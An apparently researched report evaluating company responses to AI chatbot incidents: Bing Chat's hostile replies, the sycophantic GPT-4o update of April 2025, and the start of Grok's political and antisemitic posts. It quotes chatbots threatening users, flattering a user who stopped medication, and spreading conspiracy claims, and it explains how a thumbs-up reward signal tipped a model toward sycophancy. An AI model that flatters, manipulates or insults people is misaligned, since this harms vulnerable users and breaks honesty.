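| February 24 | 6 | 100 |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 |
| March 13 | 15 | 150 |
| By March 31 | 20 | 200 |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 |

### Why a cap on turns helped

Microsoft blamed the hostile replies on the model's mirroring of a user's tone and on long conversations, which could confuse the model about which question it was answering.

Both causes arose because Bing's software sent the model the system prompt and the recent conversation with each new question, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023). After twenty hostile messages, a model is likely to continue with another.

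Mikhail Parakhin, one of the executives in charge of Bing, gave Willison a more specific account. If a user wrote rude or strange things for many turns, the model could lose track of who had written what and start predicting the user's next message instead of answering. On this account, some of Bing's insults were predictions of what the user would write.

Suppose a chatbot's system prompt runs to 1,000 words and each turn adds 250. The system prompt makes up 44% of the combined text after five turns and 12% after 30. A model doesn't weigh text simply by its length, but a longer conversation contains more text that could counteract an instruction to stay polite.

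Ordinary software outside the model could enforce the cap without any retraining. It counted the turns, asked the user to start a new topic after the fifth, and cleared the conversation, so the next question reached the model without any hostile history. Because the model itself was unchanged, it would presumably have written the same kind of reply if given the same long transcript.

Microsoft had reported trouble in conversations of 15 or more questions, so a cap of five was well below that threshold and cut off many harmless conversations. By the end of March, the company allowed 20 turns, so it evidently no longer relied on the cap alone. As part of the fix, Microsoft rewrote the system prompt many times. In late February, Parakhin described a version called "Prompt v96" as a precondition for allowing longer conversations.

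### How Microsoft described the problem

In its February 15 blog post, Microsoft usefully named the conversation length at which the trouble began and gave two plausible causes, which it presented as beliefs, not findings. It was much less frank about the behavior. It described replies that were "not necessarily helpful" and "a style we didn't intend," but did not mention that the chatbot had threatened people.

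Microsoft also wrote that Bing's copying of a user's tone "requires a lot of prompting so most of you won't run into it." Most users probably did not encounter it, since the company reported two days later that the vast majority found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Microsoft's 1% figure covers conversations of 50 or more messages, which is about 25 turns if "messages" includes Bing's replies. The trouble started at 15 turns, and Microsoft did not publish the share of conversations that reached that length. Even 1% is 10,000 out of every million conversations. Microsoft's statement also addressed how often users might meet the problem, but not how bad it was.

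The post also held users partly responsible, saying that they could provoke the chatbot into such replies. Some were certainly trying to. The explanation fits the Washington Post exchange less well, because the mention of a profession reportedly set off the anger.

On February 21, Jordi Ribas, the Microsoft vice president responsible for search and AI, acknowledged that his team still had work to do on "preventing offensive and harmful content," according to Mollman.

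### Tay and the complaint from India

In 2016, Microsoft released an earlier chatbot, Tay, on Twitter. Tay soon began posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than 24 hours. Tay was a different kind of system from Bing Chat, and Microsoft blamed the messages on what it learned while in use. But the episode showed how quickly the public can push a chatbot into offensive replies. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said in February 2023 that Tay had convinced the company it must solve such problems before trying again.

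A much more specific warning came from India on November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when a user named Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. Gupta reported that it had turned rude after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot answered that no one would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes another reply in the thread: "I do not learn or change from your feedback."

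A second user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*). The customer service representative who answered did not understand the thread and asked whether it concerned Bing.

Ben Schmidt, who worked at the mapping company Nomic, drew attention to the thread on February 20, 2023. Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, and Microsoft did not comment on them. But the chatbot's name and manner match those in the replies that made Bing notorious, and Gupta could not have been imitating those replies because the thread was almost three months older than the publicity.

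The day before Schmidt's post, Parakhin had written that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback" of this kind. Matsakis reported that Parakhin later conceded that the team seemed to have overlooked some complaints. A Microsoft spokesperson said that the company had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using earlier models, and that what it learned there had helped shape the new Bing. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if Microsoft missed complaints like Gupta's, it learned less from its Indian users than the spokesperson suggested.

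Willison guessed that the relevant teams never saw the thread because it was so hard to understand that no one passed it on. Matsakis also excused executives for not reading a few forum posts, but not for forgetting that chatbots tend to behave erratically when users provoke them.

Willison's guess is plausible, and any company of Microsoft's size receives a lot of baffling mail. But Microsoft was running a trial, the purpose of which is to collect reports like Gupta's, and the complaint reached someone answering on the company's behalf. The consumer-product rule allows a maximum of 16 working days, which, counted from Gupta's post, ended on December 16, 2022, more than seven weeks before the launch. The rule would not have covered insults, but it is a fair guide to when Microsoft should have known about them.

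### OpenAI's advice and the safety board

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had also urged Microsoft to go slowly. According to Dixit's *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (2023), OpenAI staff warned against releasing a chatbot built on an unfinished GPT-4 too early. Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023) quotes the Journal's description of the warning, which was that "it might take time to minimise the inaccurate and strange responses."

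This is a secondhand account of private conversations, and OpenAI was not a neutral adviser. It had released ChatGPT while Microsoft was still preparing Bing, which worried some Microsoft executives, and the two products would compete for the same users. Still, OpenAI's warning was about the model that Bing used, and the failure OpenAI predicted did occur.

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed powerful models before their release. In a statement for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft wrote that the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and had used them for GPT-4.

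Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the New York Times a very different account of the board in June 2024. He said Microsoft had quietly tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4. People had told him that Microsoft did this without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and did nothing to stop the wider release.

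If Kokotajlo was right, some of the Indian complaints about strange behavior went beyond a support forum and reached the body responsible for judging whether the model was safe to release, so both companies had been notified. The main weakness of his account is that he was partly repeating what others had told him.

### The denial and the reversal

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed Kokotajlo's account in the same article. He said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He added that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

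Microsoft's denial hurt Kokotajlo's credibility. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) treated the India test as his only specific complaint, noted the denial, and said readers hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed.

Later reporting supported him. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* (2025) summarizes a book excerpt in which Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not tell his directors, which became one of their grievances against him. In April 2026, the New Yorker reported that an OpenAI employee had asked one director, Tasha McCauley, in December 2022, about two months before Bing's launch, whether she knew about "the breach" in India. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*.

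Microsoft eventually confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India, but it is unclear when it did so. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) places the confirmation after the New Yorker published its investigation on April 7, 2026. However, the article names no spokesperson, quotes no statement and gives no exact date, so it may be loosely describing an earlier confirmation.

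The reversal came some time after June 4, 2024, when the New York Times published the denial, and no later than the spring of 2026. Even the earliest possible date is more than 18 months after Gupta's complaint and nearly 16 months after Bing's launch.

Shaw may have been passing on inaccurate information in good faith. But he denied the claim without qualification, and Microsoft had the records needed to verify it.

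The confirmation also makes one of Microsoft's statements from February 2023 look misleading. The company had described Sydney as an old code name for a feature "based on earlier models." That may have been accurate for the tests that began in 2020, but it encouraged reporters to think the Indian complaints concerned outdated technology. Nobody has shown which model wrote the replies to Gupta, although Microsoft says it began working with GPT-4 in the late summer of 2022, before Gupta complained.

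### The case for Microsoft

Microsoft had released Bing as a preview. People joined through a waiting list and signed in with a Microsoft account, so the company could control how many users encountered faults and act against abusers. Microsoft changed the product daily. None of the exchanges described here physically hurt anyone. The preview was also valuable to its users. Willison, who had done much to publicize Bing's worst replies, found it "really good" after using it for a few days.

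In its April 2023 paper on Bing's safeguards, Microsoft described extensive safety work before the launch. It began testing GPT-4 with OpenAI in the late summer of 2022, trying to produce harmful answers from a model without added safeguards. A team of experts then ran many rounds of similar tests on Bing itself. Microsoft also built classifiers that could withhold a reply or steer the user to another topic. The hostile replies occurred despite this work.

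Scott also told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab." He was right that hired testers are unlikely to spend two hours talking with a chatbot about its feelings. But in the India trial, Microsoft had already put a chatbot in front of ordinary users, and one of them had found and reported the problem. Microsoft needed the public release to learn of the problem only because that report had led to no action.

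Microsoft could also have found more in the lab than Scott suggested. Its April paper described an automated test in which one program plays the user in whole conversations with Bing, following templates written by experts. GPT-4 then checks the transcripts for harmful content. If Microsoft had this test before the launch, the templates evidently did not cover long, hostile conversations well enough. If it built the test afterward, the test showed that engineers can look for such failures without exposing the public to them. Parakhin called the long, rude conversation a line of attack that "we missed initially," which suggests he thought his team could have caught it.

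### Speed, candor and adequacy

On speed, one of the checklist's three standards, Microsoft did well only if its response is timed from the February launch. It acknowledged the problem within eight days and reduced it with the cap within ten. Counted from Gupta's complaint, the acknowledgment took 84 days and the cap 86. During that time, Microsoft released the chatbot to testers in more than 169 countries.

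Microsoft's candor was poor. It quickly gave a reasonable technical explanation, but it never published a dated chronology that included the Indian complaints, which the public learned about from Schmidt. In the April paper, the company wrote that it had learned about the effect of very long conversations "during the preview period," and did not mention India there. In a proper postmortem, Microsoft would have started with November 23, 2022, and asked why a support representative had no way to get Gupta's complaint to the engineers. Instead, it issued a flat denial about GPT-4 in 2024 that turned out to be false. That denial was its most serious failing, because it also discredited a former insider who was telling the truth.

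The repair to Bing itself was adequate. The cap was crude, but it worked before anyone fully understood the cause, and Microsoft relaxed it as the chatbot improved. Dixit reported that by June 2023, after several months of work, Bing could hold long conversations without unexpected outbursts, although it still often gave wrong answers.

Microsoft was slower to address how it had released the chatbot. It had gone ahead against OpenAI's reported advice and had run a trial without the required approval, which shorter conversations and a better prompt could not fix. By April 2024, it was enforcing its review more strictly. When a Microsoft research group in Beijing published a model that had skipped safety testing, the company withdrew it within hours, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*.

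## OpenAI and the sycophantic GPT-4o update, April 2025

On April 25, 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, reached all users. It made ChatGPT flatter them so heavily that the company withdrew it within four days. OpenAI published a full account of what went wrong eight days after the release began, which Microsoft never did for Bing Chat. In November, the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported that the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, which the company had not mentioned in its account. The reporters had interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

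ChatGPT's flattery ranged from comic to dangerous. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential." Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI later conceded that the model had been validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions.

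### How the training went wrong

OpenAI's engineers test many small changes to a model separately and then combine them into one update. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's "early assessment" in its postmortem was that together they may have tipped the model toward sycophancy.

One change in the update was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually indicates a real fault, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret because people often like answers that agree with them. According to Georgetown Law, Anthropic researchers found in 2023 that models of human preferences often scored a convincing answer that confirmed a common misconception higher than a more accurate one.

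OpenAI said its existing "primary reward signal" had been "holding sycophancy in check," but it did not explain what the signal measured. The new changes only had to reduce that signal's influence to cause trouble.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone asks ChatGPT whether to put their savings into a weak business idea, and the model produces a frank answer and a flattering one. The primary signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. The thumbs signal scores the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.8. A second new signal, which rewards answers for using personal details the model remembers, scores the frank answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.8.

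| Weight of each signal | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary 100% | **0.800** | 0.600 |
| Primary 75%, thumbs 25% | **0.725** | 0.650 |
| Primary 75%, personal details 25% | **0.750** | 0.650 |
| Primary 50%, thumbs 25%, personal details 25% | 0.675 | **0.700** |

An engineer who tested either new signal alone would see the frank answer score higher. With both signals added, the primary signal makes up only half of the total, and the flattering answer scores higher by 0.025. The thumbs signal alone could also reverse the result, but only if it made up more than 40% of the total.

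The update also changed when GPT-4o saved memories, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for April 25. OpenAI was cautious about how much this had contributed to the sycophancy, and the mixed results of later experiments on memory support that caution.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This explanation is simpler than the postmortem's but compatible with it. Neither OpenAI post reports a training run without the thumbs signal, which would have been the best way to confirm the two explanations.

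### Why OpenAI released the update

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these versions with some users. One version, which staff called HH, did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk with each new model and judge how it felt to use, which it called a "vibe check." The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did this for HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

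No test in the release process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025) points out that doubts about a model's personality could not block a launch the way safety tests for catastrophic risks could. OpenAI went ahead with HH.

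OpenAI's decision to release the update can be defended. Test results were good and real users approved of the update, while a few experts had the impression that something was slightly off. Testers can find something slightly off in almost any product, and a company that held back every update for that reason would release very few.

But the A/B test could not answer the experts' objection that HH flattered people, because it showed only that people liked HH. Praise that someone enjoys in a short trial may also become tiresome or harmful over several weeks. In its first post about the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

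Return visits are also an ambiguous measure, because people come back to things that are bad for them as well as things that are useful. By April 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, return visits had become an important measure at OpenAI. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said the company pays attention to them because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. OpenAI and MIT had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed anyone, since unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, but it does mean that frequent visits are poor evidence of benefit.

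OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test is the hardest part to excuse. The company had already written in its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, that they should not be sycophantic. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. By April 30, 2025, five days after HH reached all users, Thacker had built a sycophancy test with a friend and published results in *Introducing the Glazing Score* (2025). Even a rough test might have supported the Model Behavior team's unease with a number that managers would have had to justify dismissing.

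Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, agreed that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy." But in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he wrote that tests are not enough, since a company also has to know what the results mean. OpenAI's mistake in April supports his point, because the company had one relevant result, the experts' unease, and gave it too little weight.

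### From the rollout to the postmortem

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did | Days since the rollout began |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began the rollout | 0 |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed the rollout | 1 |
| Sunday, April 27 | Acknowledged the problem and, late that night, changed the system prompt | 3 |
| Monday, April 28 | Began a full rollback | 4 |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Finished the rollback and published a short explanation | 5 |
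| Friday, May 2 | Published the full postmortem | 8 |

Users complained almost immediately. OpenAI monitored use of the update for two days and decided by Sunday that it had to act. That day, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying." He promised that some fixes would come that day and others during the week.

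Late that night, staff changed the system prompt. Willison (2025) reports that they replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." OpenAI later confirmed that the line about vibes had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was a temporary measure.

The new prompt could not undo the training, as former Bing executive Parakhin pointed out (The Decoder, 2025), so OpenAI had to replace the model. It restored the earlier version for free users first, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), and for everyone by late Tuesday.

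OpenAI acknowledged the problem and reduced the harm two days after the rollout ended on April 25, removed the update after four days, and explained the cause in detail after seven. That is fast by the standards of other industries. But the company had notice earlier than these figures suggest, because its Model Behavior team had raised concerns before the release, on a date OpenAI has not published.

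### What OpenAI disclosed and what it left out

OpenAI's April 29 post contained little beyond the admission about short-term feedback and a list of planned improvements. In it, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an ordinary part of how it shapes its models. It did not reveal until May 2 that this update had used them in a new reward signal.

The postmortem was much better than OpenAI's first post. OpenAI admitted that it had no release test for sycophancy. It also said that some expert testers had been uneasy about the model, and that overruling them because users liked it "was the wrong call." Willison (2025), who had found the first post "relatively thin," was delighted with the second and compared it to a good postmortem of an outage. The postmortem deserved that praise for its account of the technical failure.

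OpenAI was less frank about the testers' objections. It wrote that nobody had "explicitly flagged" sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI's statement could still be literally true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but did not name it in a formal test report. Even so, it would lead readers to think that the testers had only a vague sense that something was wrong, when some of them had apparently identified the fault.

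OpenAI also said little about the commercial side of the decision. It listed "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but explained the launch by saying users had responded well to the model. It did not mention that HH had brought people back more often, a gain the company cared about as a business. Readers could therefore see the release as only a mistake about what users wanted.

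OpenAI told users that they now had an earlier version of GPT-4o "with more balanced responses." Its most serious omission was that this version, called GG and dating from late March, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in math, science and coding.

Neither OpenAI post named the restored version. Unlike the Times, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies it as a version from November 2024. The Times's account is more convincing because it rests on interviews with OpenAI staff and explains why they chose GG. It also fits Altman's post of April 27, which criticized the last "couple" of updates, not only the latest. If Altman was right, undoing one update could not have solved the problem, and he knew this before the rollback began.

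OpenAI's description of the restored version as "more balanced" was probably true compared with HH, the update it replaced. But the description still gave users a misleading impression, much as Toyota's assurances about its floor-mat recall had. OpenAI could have written that the restored version had a milder form of the same fault and that the company was working on a better version.

A smaller claim in the postmortem was wrong. OpenAI wrote that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle. But Altman had announced on X on April 25 that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality" (quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality*, 2025). OpenAI had also described the update in its release notes that day. The announcements' main shortcoming was that neither warned users what might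 go wrong.

The postmortem's chronology starts with the rollout and doesn't include the date of the testers' objections or the strange emails that Altman and other executives received from users in March. The postmortem also doesn't state who approved the release, how the update scored on OpenAI's tests or what score it needed to pass, all questions that Georgetown Law raised in July.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

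OpenAI promised improvements in both posts. Its later release notes and test reports make it possible to check many of them.

| Promise | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | Published sycophancy scores for GPT-5 in August 2025 | Kept |
| Improve A/B tests and other evaluations | Measured sycophancy in A/B tests and added tests for emotional reliance | Kept |
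| Block a launch over bad behavior | Disclosed no launch that it had blocked for this reason | Unknown |
| Let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase | Mentioned no such phase in its release notes | No sign of it |
| Announce even subtle updates | Announced many small changes, at least one of them late | Mostly kept |
| List known limitations of small updates | Did so for a voice update in June 2025, but not for changes of tone in 2026 | Mostly broken |
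| Offer a choice of personalities | Offered several by October 2025 | Kept |
| Seek public input on default behavior | Used some in the Model Spec of September 2025 | Kept at least once |
| Give more weight to long-term satisfaction | Continued to track return visits | Unclear |

The new sycophancy tests are the best evidence of reform. In the GPT-5 system card, its published account of the model's testing, OpenAI reported that the new default model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These measurements addressed the flaw in the HH trial, where OpenAI had measured how much people liked the answers but not how often the answers flattered them. In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance.

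These are OpenAI's own figures, and a 75% fall does not show how common sycophancy still was. Georgetown Law complained in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them. The system card partly addressed the first complaint.

It is almost impossible to judge whether OpenAI now blocks launches over bad behavior, because the public rarely hears about models that a company decided not to release. The nearest public example is from June 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. Finding the problem with its own tools was an improvement on waiting for users to complain on X, but the update had already reached the public.

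OpenAI's record on communication is mixed. It now announces changes that it might once have made silently, such as a January 2026 edit to the system prompt that made its default model more conversational. That same month, it reduced the time one model spent thinking before answering and accidentally lowered a second setting. The release notes describe the January 10 change in an entry dated February 4.

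OpenAI did not consistently keep its promise to list known limitations. In June 2025, it warned that a voice update might cause odd variations in pitch and sounds resembling advertisements. Its notes on updates to ChatGPT's tone in January, February, March and May 2026 contain no such warnings, although warnings were most needed for these updates because a tone update had gone wrong in April 2025.

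OpenAI also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when it collects feedback. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company said it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do than about how long they stayed, but that it still watched whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly.

In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen." According to four employees, Turley wrote that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI could pursue that goal without making ChatGPT more flattering, but the incentive that had favored HH remained.

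### Did ChatGPT become less sycophantic?

After the rollback, a CNN (2025) reporter asked ChatGPT whether she was a god. It answered that no evidence supported the idea that any human is literally a deity. The answer was reassuring, but a single question is limited evidence that the rollback had worked.

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, spent 21 days talking with ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a form of mathematics that could take down the internet. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) describes how the chatbot's reassurances drew Brooks deeper into the delusion. OpenAI had withdrawn the April GPT-4o update before these conversations, so the update cannot explain them.

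Broader tests suggest that the problem extends well beyond one update. Researchers gave chatbots 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Futurism's *Calling a Spade a Shovel* reports that the chatbots sided 42% of the time with users whose behavior human readers had judged inappropriate. According to *Is AI sycophantic?*, Myra Cheng, a Stanford computer scientist who led a study using 2,000 similar prompts, said that AI advice by default does not tell people they are wrong.

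No single score can settle whether a model is sycophantic, partly because researchers use the word for several habits. A model might repeat a user's political views, or take back a correct answer when the user objects, as *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) notes. Syco-bench, an independent set of tests, measures four tendencies:

- taking the user's side in an argument with a friend
- shifting its position to match the user's
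- rating an idea more highly when the user claims it
- playing along with delusional statements

Models' results on the four tests were only weakly related, so a model that does well on one may do badly on another. Results also depend on how a question is phrased. In experiments reviewed by Tech Policy Press, the sycophancy rate reached 61.75% when users argued against the chatbot's expected objection in advance, higher than when they objected during the conversation.

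This is one reason to be careful with OpenAI's results for GPT-5. A company can train a model to avoid the forms of flattery it tests for and miss others. Soon after the rollback, in an interview for *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025), Adler raised the related worry that training against obvious flattery might only teach a model to flatter less obviously.

Independent results for newer models are encouraging on the whole. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found in October 2025 that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. *DelusionEval* found a sharp drop in delusion-linked behavior only with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, ten months after the postmortem.

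Related behavior kept appearing in new models. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teasers at the end of its answers, such as "You'll never believe…" Besides flattery, the Model Behavior team had complained that HH was too eager to keep people talking, and the teasers resemble that behavior.

### GPT-4o's return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it made GPT-5 the default. Many users found the new model cold and demanded the old one back. Within days, Altman agreed to keep GPT-4o for paying customers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI also adjusted GPT-5 so that it would "feel more approachable," Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* reports. On August 10, Altman wrote that if a user was mentally fragile and prone to delusion, "we do not want the AI to reinforce that."

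OpenAI had good reasons to bring GPT-4o back. It had removed the model suddenly, and most of the people who wanted it were presumably in no danger. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Fortune that some users were losing a support system and might grieve as they would for a friend. But the users most attached to an agreeable chatbot may include those it is most likely to harm, so their enthusiasm was weak evidence that the model was safe for them. OpenAI had faced the same difficulty in April, when users' approval persuaded it to release HH.

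On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice, compared with 90 for the model o3 later that year. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune estimated was about 100,000 people. The percentage probably understates the model's popularity among users who could choose it, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying customers.

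OpenAI did not mention sycophancy in the announcement, although it wrote that GPT-4o "deserves special context." It also did not withdraw the model completely. Business customers could use it in their customized chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and developers could still reach it through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs use its models. Some users tried to build their own replacements through the API.

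### How well OpenAI responded

OpenAI responded quickly to the sycophancy of the April update. It acknowledged the problem within two days of the full release, before it knew the cause, and changed the system prompt the same night. It was slow to respond to the milder sycophancy of the March update, which appeared in the release notes on March 27. Altman implicitly criticized that update a month later, but OpenAI did not replace GPT-4o as the default model until August, and it kept a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months.

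The postmortem was far more candid than anything Microsoft published about Bing Chat. OpenAI volunteered that it had overruled its own testers, which few companies would do within a week of a public embarrassment. That openness makes the omissions easier to miss. The most important was OpenAI's failure to disclose the restored version's faults, because users could have acted on that information. Users who had read about the flattery and then heard that OpenAI had fixed it had little reason to distrust ChatGPT's praise in May.

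The repair was only partly adequate. OpenAI stopped the worst behavior and built the tests it had lacked, and its later models improved. But neither of its posts included a plan to contact people who had received dangerous encouragement, and Georgetown Law was still asking in July how OpenAI had informed them. The company could have shown every user a short notice in ChatGPT saying that answers from late April might have been unduly flattering, especially about health, money or major decisions. This could have helped someone who had stopped taking medication and was still unsure about it.

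## xAI and Grok's political and antisemitic posts, May and July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users privately in its own app and publicly on X when they tag @grok in a post. In May 2025, the public version kept bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. In July, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler," after a version of Hitler in the video game Wolfenstein 3D. Both times, xAI stopped the posts within a day and blamed a faulty change to Grok's instructions.

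xAI's explanation of the May posts is believable but gives little detail. Its July explanation is detailed and probably right about what set off the worst posts, but its timeline starts two days after that month's first antisemitic replies, and it omits a prompt change that xAI had published.

### May: the "white genocide" replies

On May 14, Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, documented Grok bringing up killings of white South African farmers in response to unrelated questions, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). One user had asked about a picture of a dog, and another about a baseball player. "White genocide" is a far-right conspiracy theory that Musk, who grew up in South Africa, has repeatedly amplified. When users complained, Grok apologized and then returned to the subject.

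The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Late on May 15, xAI announced that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, made at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, had directed the chatbot to give "a specific response on a political topic." In February, xAI had similarly blamed a former OpenAI employee for a prompt line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

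The prompt was probably the cause. Informed Comment (2025) reports that independent researchers got similar answers from Grok by adding text that told it to treat the claims as true. A standing instruction would also explain why the subject came up in answers about baseball.

xAI disclosed little else. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* notes that the company blamed an employee who had bypassed its code review, but did not identify the employee or disclose how the model had been changed. Leaving out the name was in keeping with a blameless postmortem, but xAI also left out why one person could alter a public chatbot in the middle of the night. After the February incident, xAI had almost three months to close that gap.

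On May 15, Grok also questioned whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews, suggesting that the number might have been manipulated for political reasons. xAI attributed this to the same unauthorized change. That is possible, but the South Africa replies had stopped the day before. The standard prompt that xAI published soon afterward also described Grok as "extremely skeptical," according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* (2025). An approved instruction may therefore have contributed to the Holocaust reply.

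xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could review every change. It also promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Publishing the prompts was a real concession, since few major developers did so.

### July: from Musk's announcement to the shutdown

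Musk wanted Grok to be less "politically correct." He had complained that xAI trained it on "far too much garbage" and asked X users for "divisive facts" that it could learn from, according to *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'* (Ha, 2025). On July 4, he announced that the company had improved Grok "significantly."

| Date in July 2025 (Pacific time) | Event | Included in xAI's July 12 explanation? |
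|---|---|---|
| Friday, July 4 | Musk announces an improved Grok | No |
| Saturday, July 5 | Grok blames "Jewish executives" for subversive themes in films | No |
| Sunday, July 6 | xAI publishes a new prompt that encourages "politically incorrect" claims | No |
| Monday, July 7, about 11 PM | A software update restores old instructions | Yes |
| Tuesday, July 8, morning | Staff notice the replies and start investigating | Yes |
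| Tuesday, July 8, 3:13 PM | xAI disables Grok's replies on X | Yes |
| Tuesday, July 8, evening | xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt | No |

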